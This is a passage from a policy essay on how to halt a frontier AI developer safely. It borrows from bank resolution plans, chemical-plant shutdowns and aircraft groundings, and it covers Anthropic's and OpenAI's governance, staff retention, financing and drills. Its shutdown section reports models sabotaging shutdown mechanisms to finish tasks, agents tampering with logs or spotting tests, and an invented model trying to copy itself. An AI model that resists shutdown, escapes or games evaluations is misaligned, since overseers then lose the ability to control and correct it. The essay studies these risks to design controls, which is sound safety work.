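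The government used special administration, a procedure that Parliament had created ten years earlier but nobody had tried. A court appointed administrators whose first duty was to keep customers supplied rather than to recover money for creditors. Bulb's staff went on answering the phones, and customers kept their credit balances. Octopus Energy took over the business in December 2022.

The service held up well, but the cost was hard to control. The government did not let the administrators buy energy far in advance, which is how suppliers usually protect themselves from price rises. Prices then rose again, and in November 2022 the official forecaster put the cost to the public at £6.5 billion. The eventual cost was much lower, because prices fell and Octopus later repaid nearly £3 billion. Whoever runs a halted AI developer's services would need permission to sign ordinary contracts, even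 if ministers were uncomfortable approving large payments to chip owners.

Bulb was easier to keep going than an AI developer would be. It was a retailer, and other companies owned the power stations and cables, so electricity would have reached its customers whichever company billed them. A developer usually runs its own model, so its administrators would need engineers who understood the system. They would also need somewhere to hold the safe services, something like the bridge company used for failed banks.

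Customers can also make their own preparations. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have exit plans for technology suppliers that support their critical functions. A firm has to identify an alternative, work out how to move its data and services there, and test the plan. Its contract must also oblige the supplier to keep serving it during a transition period.

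The testing is the most useful part for an AI halt. The transition period would help little if a government order took effect the same evening, as one did in June. Plans can also fail together if, say, 500 banks all name the same rival as their alternative. Each plan may look sound on its own, but the rival might have spare capacity for only 50 banks. A regulator that collected the plans could spot this. It could also ask hospitals and power companies for similar plans, since the EU law covers only finance.

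### Shutting down in a safe order

Agents, which carry out tasks on their own, are harder to stop than chatbots. Perez compares the problem to shutting down a chemical plant. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive materials under control, so cutting the power can cause the explosion the operator wanted to prevent. Trained staff therefore follow a written shutdown sequence. Automatic systems back them up, and these are usually designed to move the plant to a safe state if the systems themselves lose power or signal.

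An agent that stops halfway through a job may have sold a client's shares without buying the replacements, or deleted old records before saving new ones. Based on the chemical-plant approach, an orderly shutdown might go like this:

1. Staff stop giving the agents new tasks.
2. They cancel the passwords and digital keys that let agents do things that are hard to undo, such as making payments or deleting files.
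3. People or conventional software take over anything that has to keep running, such as a hospital's appointment system.
4. Staff cancel scheduled tasks and, where possible, recall instructions that agents have already sent to other systems.
5. They save a record of what each agent was doing, then shut it down.
6. They search for copies still running elsewhere.

This order suits agents that cooperate. One that is trying to escape could use the extra time, so staff would need to cut its network connection and revoke all its keys at once, and accept some damage from unfinished work. Machinery standards similarly distinguish a controlled stop from an immediate loss of power. The plan should specify which findings call for each kind of stop, since staff may have only minutes to choose.

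Staff cannot rely on telling an agent to stop. In experiments that Perez describes, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Those tests were artificial, and resistance was much less common in realistic ones. Agents can also be too obedient. One shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had copied its owner's display name. The controls should therefore be outside the agent's reach and should check who is giving the order.

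Attackers target shutdown systems too. In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

A halt should normally preserve the model's weights. Deleting them would make the halt irreversible, destroy evidence, and give developers more reason to resist. But stored weights can be stolen. One option is to keep an encrypted copy offline and divide the key between the developer and an outside body, so that neither can restart the model alone.

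Logs, the records of what a model and its users did, are just as important, because investigators need them to find out what happened and whether it has stopped. An agent might tamper with its own logs, so the system should continuously send copies to a store that the agent cannot change. An immediate shutdown would then lose very little of this record. But keeping data can damage relations with customers, as Anthropic acknowledged about its policy of keeping their Fable 5 data for 30 days to help detect misuse.

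Halting an AI developer's dangerous activity could also disable its monitoring and security systems, which may run on the same computers or depend on the same staff. A similar problem caused a rail disaster in the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic in July 2013. An engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million liters of crude oil on a slope above the town. He set too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on air brakes powered by the locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters put out the blaze and followed a sensible rule by shutting off the engine, but nobody checked whether the train would stay in place without it. The air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people.

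### Conditions for restarting

Aviation has clearer conditions for restarting than any of the AI rules Perez surveyed. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after a second crash, without setting a date for its return. In November 2020 it lifted the ban and listed the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly again. Pilots also needed new training. The agency had grounded the Boeing 787 over battery fires in 2013, and it let those planes fly again once operators had modified the batteries, without waiting for the accident investigation to finish.

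A restart should probably depend on proof that the danger has gone. A fixed restart date encourages a developer to wait instead of fixing the problem, while requiring a full explanation of the failure first could keep a safe system offline for years. Such proof is harder to get for AI. An engineer can inspect a modified battery, but a model that passes a test may still fail against a slightly different attack.

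The June order gave Anthropic no standard to meet. Its letter did not specifically describe the security concern, and officials then rejected the company's first repairs. A better order would specify the test, who will run it, how quickly the holder must answer when the developer says it is ready, and the passing score. Requiring a repair to block every possible attack would amount to a permanent ban if Anthropic is right that no developer can yet achieve that.

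Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, a common scale for rating the severity of techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. It would score each technique on how much new ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. Whoever holds the power to halt could use this scale to decide when to halt a model and when to let it return. But the developers have an interest in a lenient scale, so an independent body should set the level that counts as dangerous.

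The test should also measure how often the repaired model blocks legitimate requests. Officials will tend to ask for ever stricter filters if they would be blamed for an attack but not for a blocked debugging request. Publishing the rates of both missed attacks and wrongly blocked requests would make that visible. Returning the model in stages also helps, because the holder can see how the repair works for a hundred organizations before millions of people use it.

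## Protecting the power from those a halt would hurt

The people a halt would hurt can defeat the power to halt in two ways. They can abolish or overrule whoever holds it, or they can leave, so that the holder controls an empty company. Charters and contracts can provide some protection against both, but less against the second.

### Who can overrule Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees when full. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company designed it to insulate them from any financial interest in Anthropic. They choose their own successors and serve one-year terms. Nearly everyone else with a vote at Anthropic would lose money in a halt. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, sets out who holds what:

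| Share class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | At most 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |
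| T | The trust | Elects and removes most directors | None |

Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at November's offer price of $83. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, but that would still leave each with about $4 billion at stake.

Investors used to be able to end the trust without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped to draft the original rules as the company's lawyers, describes a failsafe against the trustees. A large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust on its own, and the required majority rose over time. Longterm Wiki records a threshold of 85% of voting power in an older charter. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, saw the failsafe as a reason to doubt the whole arrangement. As late as June 2026,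 *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could still end the trust and remove its directors.

The new share classes changed who can assemble such a majority. On any question where the founders' share counts, all other shareholders together have 49.9% of the votes. If the old 85% threshold still applied and included that share, nobody could end the trust without the founders, and the founders would need about 70% of the other shareholders' votes. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can still overrule the trust. Anyone relying on the trust would need to check the exact vote required in the charter and trust agreement that Anthropic filed with the prospectus, because the older thresholds come from documents the company has since replaced.

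Founders and staff also have a quicker way to block the trust. One of its four directors holds a designated seat. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) explains that if the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to an employee vote. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, that committee includes Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, a founder and the chief executive's sister.

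Suppose the board refuses to halt a model, and the trust tries to replace its four directors with people who will. The trust can change three seats freely. The founders' votes normally decide who holds three others, so the designated director has the deciding vote, and employees may get to choose that director. Staff who expect to lose money or jobs could then block the halt without resigning.

An empty seat weakens the trust further. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still vacant in late October. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that, under the charter in force before the share sale, the chief executive could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. If the six remaining directors had split evenly over a halt, the chief executive might have decided whether his own company halted.

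If the founders cannot reach a majority on how to vote their special share, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. A halt that divided the founders could therefore give investors control of general shareholder votes just when they had most reason to be angry.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), published before the prospectus, overstated the trust's usual role by describing it as able to block important decisions.

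Anthropic's safety policy gives the trust one direct and well-designed power. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. But if their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make much of the danger unavoidable, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve it, according to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*. Because management needs the trust's approval, unsure trustees can hold up a release by doing nothing, whereas under most halt powers doing nothing lets the developer carry on. A designer could require the same approval for every major release and put the requirement in the charter, which managers would find harder to change than a company policy.

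If management ignored the trust's rights, the trustees, the company or the founders could sue. An outside investor would need at least 10% of the relevant voting shares, held for a year and throughout the lawsuit, which might mean owning around $100 billion of stock. The trustees would probably have to bring the case, so they need legal funding that management cannot cut off.

Investors alone therefore look unable to remove the trust before or during a halt, but founders and employees acting together apparently can. To reduce this risk, the charter could say that once an evaluator reports a finding that might justify a halt, no vote to remove the holder or change its powers takes effect for 90 days. If this freeze started later, the founders could act while the trust was still deciding whether to order a halt.

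### Who can overrule OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's staff have no comparable vote. In October 2025, OpenAI promised the California and Delaware attorneys general that the foundation would control the company's board and that the foundation's safety committee could stop releases, so OpenAI would presumably need those officials' agreement to weaken either power. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino that he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask for changes if its structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price. The attorneys general would not lose money in a halt, but they are elected, and their successors may care less about the agreement.

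The foundation itself has a financial reason to avoid a halt. Its 26% stake in the company was worth about $220 billion at the spring 2026 valuation, so a halt that cut the company's value by a tenth would leave the foundation with about $22 billion less for its charitable work. Anthropic's trust doesn't have this conflict because its share carries no economic rights.

The foundation's board still overlaps heavily with the company's, although Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's. Stokel-Walker reports that in September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment is a modest improvement, but it is hard to say whether the committee would overrule the chief executive.

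Those who would lose from a halt could not easily vote the foundation out, but they might still force it to give way. OpenAI's investors and staff had no vote to dismiss its board in 2023, yet the board gave way because the staff were ready to leave.

### Keeping suppliers and lenders

A legislature could impose a stay like the one in bank resolution, but extend it to ordinary notice clauses. Without such a law, the board could refuse to sign any large computing contract or loan that lacks a clause with the same effect. A supplier that accepts the clause gives up the freedom to resell its chips, and will charge the developer for that.

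Foreign suppliers may ignore a stay if their own courts do not recognize it. The developer can limit the damage by running essential services in domestic data centers, or by asking a foreign supplier to post a deposit that it forfeits if it cuts off service.

A developer can lose funding without anyone cancelling a contract. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. A halt could make Anthropic miss a target and lose the funding even if Google wanted to be patient. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in November, which left $10 billion that the company could still request under the agreement. A stay on cancellation would not protect that money, so the contract would need to exclude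 the period of the halt from the revenue test.

Broadcom's financing could be more useful, because it lets an Anthropic subsidiary pay rent on Broadcom's equipment with up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash. The notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period, and the interest is added to the debt every quarter. After a year, $10 billion of rent would become a debt of $10.9 billion at the lower rate or $11.4 billion at the higher one. Anthropic could therefore keep those chips through a long halt without spending cash on them, unless the halt gave Broadcom the right to refuse new notes. The holder of the power to halt should find out beforehand whether it would.

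### Keeping the staff

Nobody can force engineers to work, and California, where both companies are based, bars most clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor, so the holder of the power can only make staying more attractive.

Employment contracts can promise that shares will keep vesting during a halt and that everyone who stays for six months will receive a cash bonus. Paying 500 key researchers $10 million each would cost the owners $5 billion. The bonus should be in cash because a halt may cut the value of the shares. An independent trustee should hold the money, since managers who opposed the halt might otherwise refuse to pay it. The bonus will not keep people if a rival offers more, or if they are leaving out of loyalty to a dismissed leader or because they think the halt is wrong.

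Anthropic's Class E shares give employees little reason to stay. An employee who joins a rival loses the shares, according to Rijo, but they have no economic rights, so she loses only a vote.

The most damaging case is when a single company offers jobs to the whole staff, as Microsoft did in 2023. A developer can ask its investors and suppliers to promise, as part of a larger contract, not to recruit its staff during a halt. But California courts have refused to enforce some similar promises, and a stand-alone agreement between competitors not to recruit would probably break antitrust law. In 2010 the US Justice Department sued Apple, Google and four other companies for agreeing not to approach one another's employees. Four of the companies later paid $415 million to settle a workers' lawsuit.

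Merger law may work better. When Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, in 2024, Britain's competition authority decided it could review the hiring as a merger, though it then cleared the deal. A statute could require a company to get approval before hiring more than, say, a tenth of a halted developer's technical staff within six months. Employees would get fewer job offers under this rule, so it would be fairer if they also received retention bonuses. The rule would not stop employees from founding their own company or moving to an employer abroad.

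### Keeping the money

Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its November share sale and a private sale alongside it, on top of the $131 billion it already had. But management can spend that cash on anything, including more chips. It would protect a halt more reliably if the company set part of it aside and let only the holder of the halting power release it.

Sharma suggests that boards ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay before each launch. If Anthropic pays $750 billion for computing evenly over ten years, as assumed earlier, 90 days of payments would be about $18.5 billion. A $30 billion reserve would cover that and the $5 billion of bonuses, and leave some for ordinary wages. It would use about an eighth of the company's cash. Shareholders would bear the lower return on the idle money, and a longer halt would eventually exhaust the reserve.

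A developer with less cash could instead pay a bank a fee to keep a credit line open. Loan agreements often let the bank refuse to lend if the borrower's business deteriorates badly, and a halt would probably qualify. The developer would therefore need an agreement that bars the bank from refusing because of a halt.

Developers should also tell investors in advance that a halt is possible, which would weaken any case investors brought over one. Anthropic's directors already have some protection because the company is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its public mission alongside profit. Whoever sells the shares bears the cost of the warning through a lower price. If buyers saw a 5% chance of a halt that would cut the company's value by a fifth, they should pay about 1% less, or $14 billion less for a company worth $1.4 trillion.

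But a warning does little if investors don't take it seriously. OpenAI used to tell investors it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", and this did not restrain Microsoft in 2023. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. If so, its shareholders may be no better prepared.

Convertible debt addresses the narrower problem that a halted developer may be unable to repay its loans. The loan contract could require the lender to accept shares at a fixed price instead of repayment if a halt lasts more than 60 days. Lenders would charge more interest for this risk, and conversion would leave existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. However, conversion would bring in no new cash and would not reduce future payments for computing, which make up most of Anthropic's commitments. It would also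 give lenders a strong reason to lobby for an end to the halt before day 60.

### How much of the reaction these remedies must remove

In the earlier invented example, a full reaction would cost $190 billion, and the holder could tolerate only $40 billion of that. The remedies therefore have to remove at least $150 billion, or 79% of the reaction cost. Here is one way that might happen, with an invented breakdown:

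| Cause of the reaction cost, in billions of dollars | Full reaction | Remedy | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff leave | 85 | Retention pay and limits on mass hiring | 65 | 20 |
| Suppliers and lenders end contracts | 50 | Stay | 45 | 5 |
| Cash runs out | 40 | Reserve, committed credit and convertible debt | 35 | 5 |
| Investors sue or sell in a panic | 15 | Advance warning | 10 | 5 |
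| Total | 190 | | 155 | 35 |

Including the direct cost of $60 billion, the halt now costs $95 billion and avoids $100 billion of expected harm, so the holder orders it with only $5 billion to spare. Without the advance warning to investors, the halt would cost $105 billion and the holder would not order it. The staff remedies matter most. They would have to remove $45 billion of the $85 billion even if every other reaction disappeared. If they removed only half of the $85 billion, the halt would cost $117.5 billion even with all the other remedies working as planned.

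The table lists the four causes separately, but each affects the others. An engineer is less likely to leave if her wages are safe and the chips are still available, so the reserve and the stay may reduce departures too. A stay also does little good if the people who know how to use the chips have left.

Remedies can also help by changing what the holder expects. If the reaction is all or nothing, remedies only have to lower the holder's estimate of the chance of a full reaction to below about 21%. A designer with little money or political support should probably start by making narrow halts possible, since those can be worthwhile without any of these remedies.

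### The risk of entrenching a bad holder

Each of these protections would also protect a holder who was wrong. Gioino describes a paper by Fried and Idan Reiter that uses the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's as a warning. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, and several American states sold their Unilever investments in response. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever later spun off its ice cream businesses.

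The case is good evidence that protected directors can achieve the opposite of what they want, but weaker evidence of how much they cost investors. Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion of market value in the following months, but it also warned about rising costs in the week of the announcement and made an unpopular bid for part of GlaxoSmithKline six months later. The paper also compares only three companies, and the other two are OpenAI and Anthropic.

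Fried prefers Anthropic's structure because investors could end the trust, so he expects the trustees would back off from a plan that investors strongly disliked. That check is sensible for most business decisions, but it would be a serious defect for a halt. Investors will nearly always dislike a halt, and trustees who back off whenever investors object cannot credibly threaten one.

The holder of the power should be removable, but not by the people a halt would hurt, and not in time to cancel the halt. A court could remove a trustee for misconduct at any time. Shareholders could still vote to replace the trustees, but the 90-day freeze would delay the result. A judge could lift the halt sooner if the evidence did not support it. The protection should cover only the power to halt, because trustees do not need the same security when they give their views on pay or marketing.

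This would not satisfy someone who thinks 90 days is too long for a mistaken halt. If such a halt stopped all sales, Anthropic could lose about $16 billion in revenue at its third-quarter rate. But a removal that takes effect at once would make it easy to defeat a justified halt, and for the most dangerous models that seems worse than letting a mistaken halt run for 90 days.

Anthropic's founders are also hard to remove from control. Issuing new shares does not dilute their 50.1%, and they keep it until the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. After that, KSL reports, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which will slow investors' efforts to replace them. This arrangement protects a halt from angry shareholders if the founders support it, but it also protects founders who oppose one. The freeze on removing the trust should therefore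 bind the founders' votes as well as everyone else's.

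## Writing the halt plan in advance and testing it

A cash reserve or a retention bonus is of little use in an emergency if nobody knows who can release the money, so someone has to write down beforehand who will do what. Large banks in the United States have had to write plans for their own failure since 2012, and their experience is the best guide to what such a plan can achieve.

### What a bank has to show

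Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act requires a large bank to explain how it could go through ordinary bankruptcy without seriously harming the financial system. *Resolution Plans* (2019), in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the detailed rules, which were still in force in July 2026. They apply mainly to banking groups with at least $250 billion in assets. The eight largest American groups file a resolution plan every two years, and most others file every three. The bank's directors must approve the plan before it is filed.

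A full plan has to cover:

- the bank's critical operations, meaning those whose failure would threaten American financial stability, and the staff, computer systems, contracts and subsidiaries that each one relies on
- how much money each major part of the group would need, and where it would come from
- how long each step would take
- anything that could stop the plan from working, with a timetable for fixing it

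The bank has to allow for failing during a severe recession, and it cannot count on a government rescue.

The Federal Reserve and the FDIC review the plan together and normally have 12 months to respond. In this law, "not credible" describes the plan itself, rather than anyone's willingness to use it. The agencies look for deficiencies, which are weaknesses that could make the plan unworkable. A lesser weakness, which only raises questions about whether the plan would work, counts as a shortcoming and may become a deficiency if the bank ignores it. If the agencies find a plan not credible, the penalties build up slowly:

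1. The bank normally has 90 days to submit a better plan.
2. If the new plan also fails, the agencies can demand more capital or cash, or restrict the bank's growth and activities.
3. If the bank still has not fixed the plan two years later, they can order it to sell businesses.

Both agencies must agree at every step. Once the bank fails, a court or receiver is free to ignore the plan. The plan can make an orderly failure cheaper, but officials can still choose a rescue.

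### The record from 2012 to 2026

Banks filed their first plans in 2012. The largest got no chance to discuss feedback specific to their own plans until August 2014, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2014). Regulators then criticized the plans of all 11 banks in this first group. According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies provide feedback on second round resolution plans of "First-Wave" filers* (2014), the banks had made unrealistic assumptions about how customers, investors and trading partners would behave. They had also failed to make, or even identify, the structural changes they would need in order to fail in an orderly way.

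The agencies told the banks to simplify their legal structures, keep shared services running during a failure, and put stays into their financial contracts. They also wanted proof that the banks could produce reliable information quickly. The FDIC found all 11 plans not credible, but the Federal Reserve did not, so no penalties could follow.

The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016) reports the first plans that it and the FDIC jointly rejected, in April 2016. These were the plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo, which had until October to fix the deficiencies. Only the FDIC rejected Goldman Sachs's plan, and only the Federal Reserve rejected Morgan Stanley's, so neither bank faced penalties. If one agency's objection had been enough, seven of the eight largest American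 banks would have had their plans rejected instead of five.

Four of the five banks satisfied the agencies, but Wells Fargo failed because it had not done enough to simplify its subsidiaries or protect its shared services. In December the agencies barred it from setting up international banking units or buying any non-bank company (Federal Reserve, *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions*, 2016). They also threatened to cap the size of its non-bank business if its next attempt failed. Wells Fargo submitted a better plan in March 2017, and the agencies lifted the limits in April (Federal Reserve, *Agencies announce Wells Fargo has remediated resolution plan deficiencies*, 2017).

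The Wells Fargo case is fairly good evidence that modest penalties can make a company rewrite a plan. The limits on the bank were painful enough to matter but mild enough for regulators to impose, whereas regulators have never made a bank sell a business under these rules.

Reviews have since become much gentler. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026) reports no shortcomings or deficiencies in the latest plans of the eight largest American banks or of 56 foreign ones. In September 2026 the agencies questioned whether American Express's plan was feasible. Sanneh's *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will* (2026) reports that they still cited no formal deficiencies in that plan or those of the 14 other banks in the review.

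The FDIC is cutting back a separate rule that requires plans from insured banks rather than their parent companies. Its June 2026 proposal would remove more than half of the required contents, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026). It would exempt 16 of the 48 banks that now file, the ABA Banking Journal reported. The FDIC has already excused every bank from filing under this rule in October 2026 and in 2027 (KPMG, 2026). The proposal would not change section 165(d), but the FDIC expects to discuss changes to that process with the Federal Reserve.

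### Paperwork or real change?

The Comptroller of the Currency, Jonathan Gould, used to draft these plans for banks and is now their leading critic. In *Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould* (2026), he called them the product of "an extensive compliance exercise" and said managers could not easily consult them in a crisis. He noted that neither Silicon Valley Bank's failure nor Credit Suisse's followed the bank's plan, and proposed that large banks file only every five to ten years. In May he abstained from the FDIC's vote on the latest reviews, explaining that the failure of one of the largest banks would almost certainly not go according to plan (Gould, 2026).

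He is probably right, but a plan can be useful even if events don't follow it. A list of contracts that a failure would break is just as helpful if officials choose a different buyer. His two examples are also weak evidence about the American parent-company plans. Silicon Valley Bank's plan came under the separate FDIC rule, and Swiss authorities handled Credit Suisse. None of the eight largest American banks has failed since the plans began.

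The plans would have been worth writing even without a bank failure if they had made banks simpler, but the early evidence was discouraging. The Office of Financial Research (2016), part of the Treasury, found from the public parts of the plans that the largest banks had become neither less complex nor less connected to one another. Four eliminated no major subsidiaries between 2013 and 2014, after regulators asked them to simplify (Roland, 2016, *Four banks didn't cut any units despite US 'living will' requests*). JPMorgan Chase still had more than 2,500 legal entities, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulator*.

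That research covered the years before the joint rejections. Later figures show only a slight improvement. According to *'Living wills' show some G-Sibs will be simpler to resolve*, the number of units that the eight banks considered important enough to plan for fell from 170 in 2017 to 166 in 2019. Some of that drop could come from banks relabeling units.

Counting subsidiaries may also be the wrong test. Correa and Goldberg (2020) accept that complexity makes a failed bank more expensive to resolve, but find that it can also reduce risk by diversifying the bank's business. The more important changes were probably the stays in financial contracts, the service contracts that continue through a failure, and the loss-absorbing debt at parent companies. Separate rules required some of these, so the plans deserve only part of the credit. Gould himself complains that the planning guidance made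 banks reorganize, which is some evidence that the guidance was more than paperwork.

### What a halt plan should contain

The closest thing most AI developers have to a halt plan is a safety framework, a published policy on how the company will handle severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from older high-risk industries. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Many companies wrote only that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision. The scores measure written commitments, so a company could behave better or worse than its score. But someone with the power to order a halt could not use documents like these to carry it out.

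A halt plan would need at least the following parts.

| Part of the plan | What it should contain | One way to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Activities and dependencies | Everything the holder might stop, and the staff, chips, software and contracts it shares with other work | Switch off one activity and see what else fails |
| Fallback models | Which model takes over, its capacity, and whether it has the same flaws | Send it a tenth of normal traffic |
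| Essential users | Customers who cannot switch in time, and how many days each would need | Ask a few to switch for a day |
| Contracts | Loans, leases and supply deals that a halt would end or make payable at once | Have an outside lawyer read the 20 largest |
| Key staff | Who can carry out the halt, run the safe services and repair the model, with a deputy for each | Call the deputies without warning |
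| Cash | Needs for 30 and 90 days, with and without income from the fallback model | Have an auditor confirm where the money is and who can release it |
| Messages | Drafts for staff, customers, suppliers, investors and governments | Show them to outsiders and note what they ask |
| Restart | The test, who runs it, the passing score and the deadline for an answer | Run the test on a current model |

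The plan should also state what the developer is not allowed to assume, just as banks cannot count on a rescue in theirs. The developer should have to assume that a rival will offer jobs to its best researchers on the first day of the halt, and that nobody will lift the halt early.

The developer should write most of the plan because it knows its own systems and contracts. But Gould objects to the FDIC handing its central task to the banks it may have to take over, and the same objection applies here. Whoever holds the power to halt should therefore keep a separate file that the developer's managers cannot see. The file would name replacement managers, the lawyers who would defend the order, and the engineers who would carry it out if their superiors refused.

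A five-year-old halt plan would be useless to an AI developer. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in 11 months. Banks have to notify regulators within 45 days of a major merger or a basic change in their strategy for handling their own failure. An AI developer could be required to update its halt plan before releasing a leading model or signing a very large contract.

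The holder should review the plan with an outside evaluator, and an objection from either should be enough to fail it. This would fail more plans unjustifiably than the joint rule for banks, which requires both regulators to object. But at first the developer would only have to rewrite a failed plan, so a mistake does little harm.

A developer that failed the test could have 90 days to fix its plan, as banks do. If it failed again, a regulator could block new releases or large new computing contracts until it passed. If it still had not passed after two years, the regulator could order it to move the safe services into a separate company. A board without these legal powers could refuse to approve the next release or withhold executives' bonuses.

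### A worked plan for the first 90 days

The invented developer's model tried to copy itself in 6 of 200 test runs. A regulator holds the powers suggested so far, including the power to issue a short first order and to stay contracts. Because the danger is that the model escapes, the order covers public and internal use of the model and the training of its successor. The developer keeps serving customers with an older model that the evaluator has put through the same test.

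Suppose the developer normally earns $6 billion a month and has a $30 billion reserve that only the holder can release. The older model brings in 60% of normal income in the first month and 50% after that.

| Billions of dollars | First 30 days | All 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Computing payments | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| Wages and other running costs | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Bonuses set aside for 500 key researchers | 5.0 | 5.0 |
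| Refunds and help for essential users | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Income from the older model | −3.6 | −9.6 |
| Cash needed | 9.4 | 18.9 |
| Cash needed if the older model also has to stop | 13.0 | 28.5 |

The reserve would last 90 days with no income, but only $1.5 billion would be left. A $4 billion loan that became payable because of the halt would exhaust the reserve before the 90 days were up, so the list of contracts has to come before the cash estimate.

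The plan might then run as follows.

| Time | Decision | Reserve used, in billions | Who is most likely to defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | Engineers cut the model's network access, cancel its keys and secure the weights | 5.0, all for bonuses | Managers, by refusing to carry out the order |
| Day 1 | The holder publishes the finding and tells staff how it will protect their pay | 5.1 | Researchers with offers from rivals |
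| Day 3 | A second official decides whether to extend the order | 5.4 | Officials, under pressure from other departments |
| Day 7 | An outside reviewer examines the evidence | 6.0 | Researchers who have waited to see what others do |
| Day 21 | The developer submits its repair for testing | 8.1 | Customers who had expected the model back |
| Day 30 | The holder checks the cash and the resignations | 9.4 | Lenders, if the halt breaks a loan condition |
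| Day 60 | The developer submits a second repair, which passes | 14.2 | Investors, by suing or lobbying |
| Day 90 | All customers have the model back | 18.9 | Suppliers whose notice periods would have ended |

In the first hour, the holder needs at least two engineers who have agreed in advance to carry out a halt order and have the access to do it. Everyone else, including investors, should hear about the halt at the same time, because a leak would let the best-informed people act first.

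The greatest risk during the first week is that researchers will leave. In 2023 Microsoft took only three days to offer jobs to all of OpenAI's staff. Under this plan, researchers who left would forfeit their $10 million bonuses, which would be shared among those who stayed. If 100 left, the others would get $12.5 million each. A rival that wanted the best 50 could still match the bonus for about $500 million, which a large company might be willing to pay. So the plan also needs a deputy for everyone whose knowledge is essential to the repair.

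Day 21 is probably the hardest day for the holder. Suppose the repaired model tries to escape in 20 of 2,000 new runs, or 1%, down from 3%. The developer argues that the problem is two-thirds solved. The plan requires 2,000 runs with no attempts, so the holder keeps the halt in place. Without a number agreed beforehand, the holder would have to invent a standard while customers were demanding the model back.

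If a model makes no attempts in 200 runs, its true rate of attempts could still plausibly be as high as 1.5%. With no attempts in 2,000 runs, that upper limit falls to about 0.15%. Neither figure helps much if the model can recognize the test and behave differently, so the evaluator should vary the test as well as run it many times.

Without a stay, a supplier that gave 90 days' notice on the first day of a halt could take back its chips at the end, on day 90, just as customers were returning.

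If the second repair had failed, the reserve would have lasted until about day 160, or day 96 if the older model had also stopped. The plan should therefore set a date, perhaps day 75, for the holder to choose between retiring the model permanently and taking over the company. Otherwise the money could run out before the holder decides, which would end the halt whether or not the model was safe.

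### Drills and short real halts

A timed drill can find the practical mistakes. The FDIC's proposed fee discount for banks that can supply data quickly works on this principle. At an AI developer, an outside observer could time staff as they move customers to the fallback model, cancel every agent's keys, and list the contracts that a halt would break.

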